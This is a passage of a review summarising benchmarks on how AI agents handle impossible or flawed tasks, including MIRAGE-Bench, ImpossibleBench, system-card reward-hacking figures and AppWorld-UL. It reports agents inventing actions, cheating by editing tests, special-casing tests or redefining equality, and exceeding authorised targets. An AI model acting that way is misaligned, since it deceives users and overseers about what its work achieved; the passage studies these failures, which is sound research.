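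*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents invent actions. The researchers froze agents once evidence of a problem was visible and asked for the next action. In one kind of test, the user asked for something that didn't fit the environment, such as filling in a form field that didn't exist. An agent could report the problem, keep looking, or act as if the field were there. Depending on the model, agents invented something in 34.8% to 65.0% of these cases. GPT-4o did so in 59%, and its scores imply that it clearly reported the problem in only about 8%.

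A language model did the grading and matched human judgements in about three quarters of a sample, so the figures are rough. The agents also used models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for programming tasks to conflict with the task descriptions, so no correct program could pass them all. For example, a test might require a function to return 5 when the description says 4. They told the agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed every test had cheated.

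GPT-5 cheated in 54% of the realistic software tasks where the tests contradicted each other, and in 76% of those where a single expected value was wrong. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or defined a value that would equal anything compared with it.

When agents could stop and submit a flag asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Zhong and colleagues also tried the flag on the original, solvable tasks and found only a small drop in performance, so needless stops were not a serious problem there. The planner–executor results lack this check.

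Wording also mattered on a set of shorter programming problems, where GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed ones. The software tasks already used the same strict instruction to stop, but GPT-5 still cheated more than half the time, so instructions alone aren't reliable.

### Newer models on impossible tasks

Developers now run similar tests before releasing a model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the share of impossible tasks on which the model found an illegitimate way to "succeed".

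| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than its predecessor in every condition, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems after a warning. The warning seems to have made Opus 4.6 worse at computer tasks, for no obvious reason.

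OpenAI reports a sharper improvement in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, which describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The result also doesn't show whether the model tells the user when it can't do a task, since a model that gave up and said nothing would also have stayed within its limits.

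### Reporting the problem and finishing the job

A good report often leads to a new objective for the agent to carry out. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated versions of everyday apps. In one task, the user asks an agent to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist. To succeed, the agent has to tell the user, get the right address, and send the email there. A language model plays the user and reveals the alternative only when the agent raises the problem.

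The benchmark has 516 tasks, of which 102 contain only this kind of obstacle. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best, each completing 61.8% of the 102 when they wrote short programs to operate the apps, but only 25.5% and 28.4%, respectively, when they called the apps' functions directly. Opus 4.7 did better on the impossible requests than on ambiguous ones, where it completed 50.0%, probably because a failed email stops the work.

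Most of the difficulty came from dealing with the user. Across all 516 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 41.8% of the time when it had to ask for the missing information and 78.1% when it had the information from the start. Some agents never noticed the problem, while others noticed it and invented a solution instead of asking. Agents also asked questions too vague for the user to answer, or got a good answer and then forgot part of the original request.

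The simulated user always has an acceptable alternative ready. Real users may need to see the options first or may prefer to drop the task, and an agent that kept pressing them for a new goal would get in their way.
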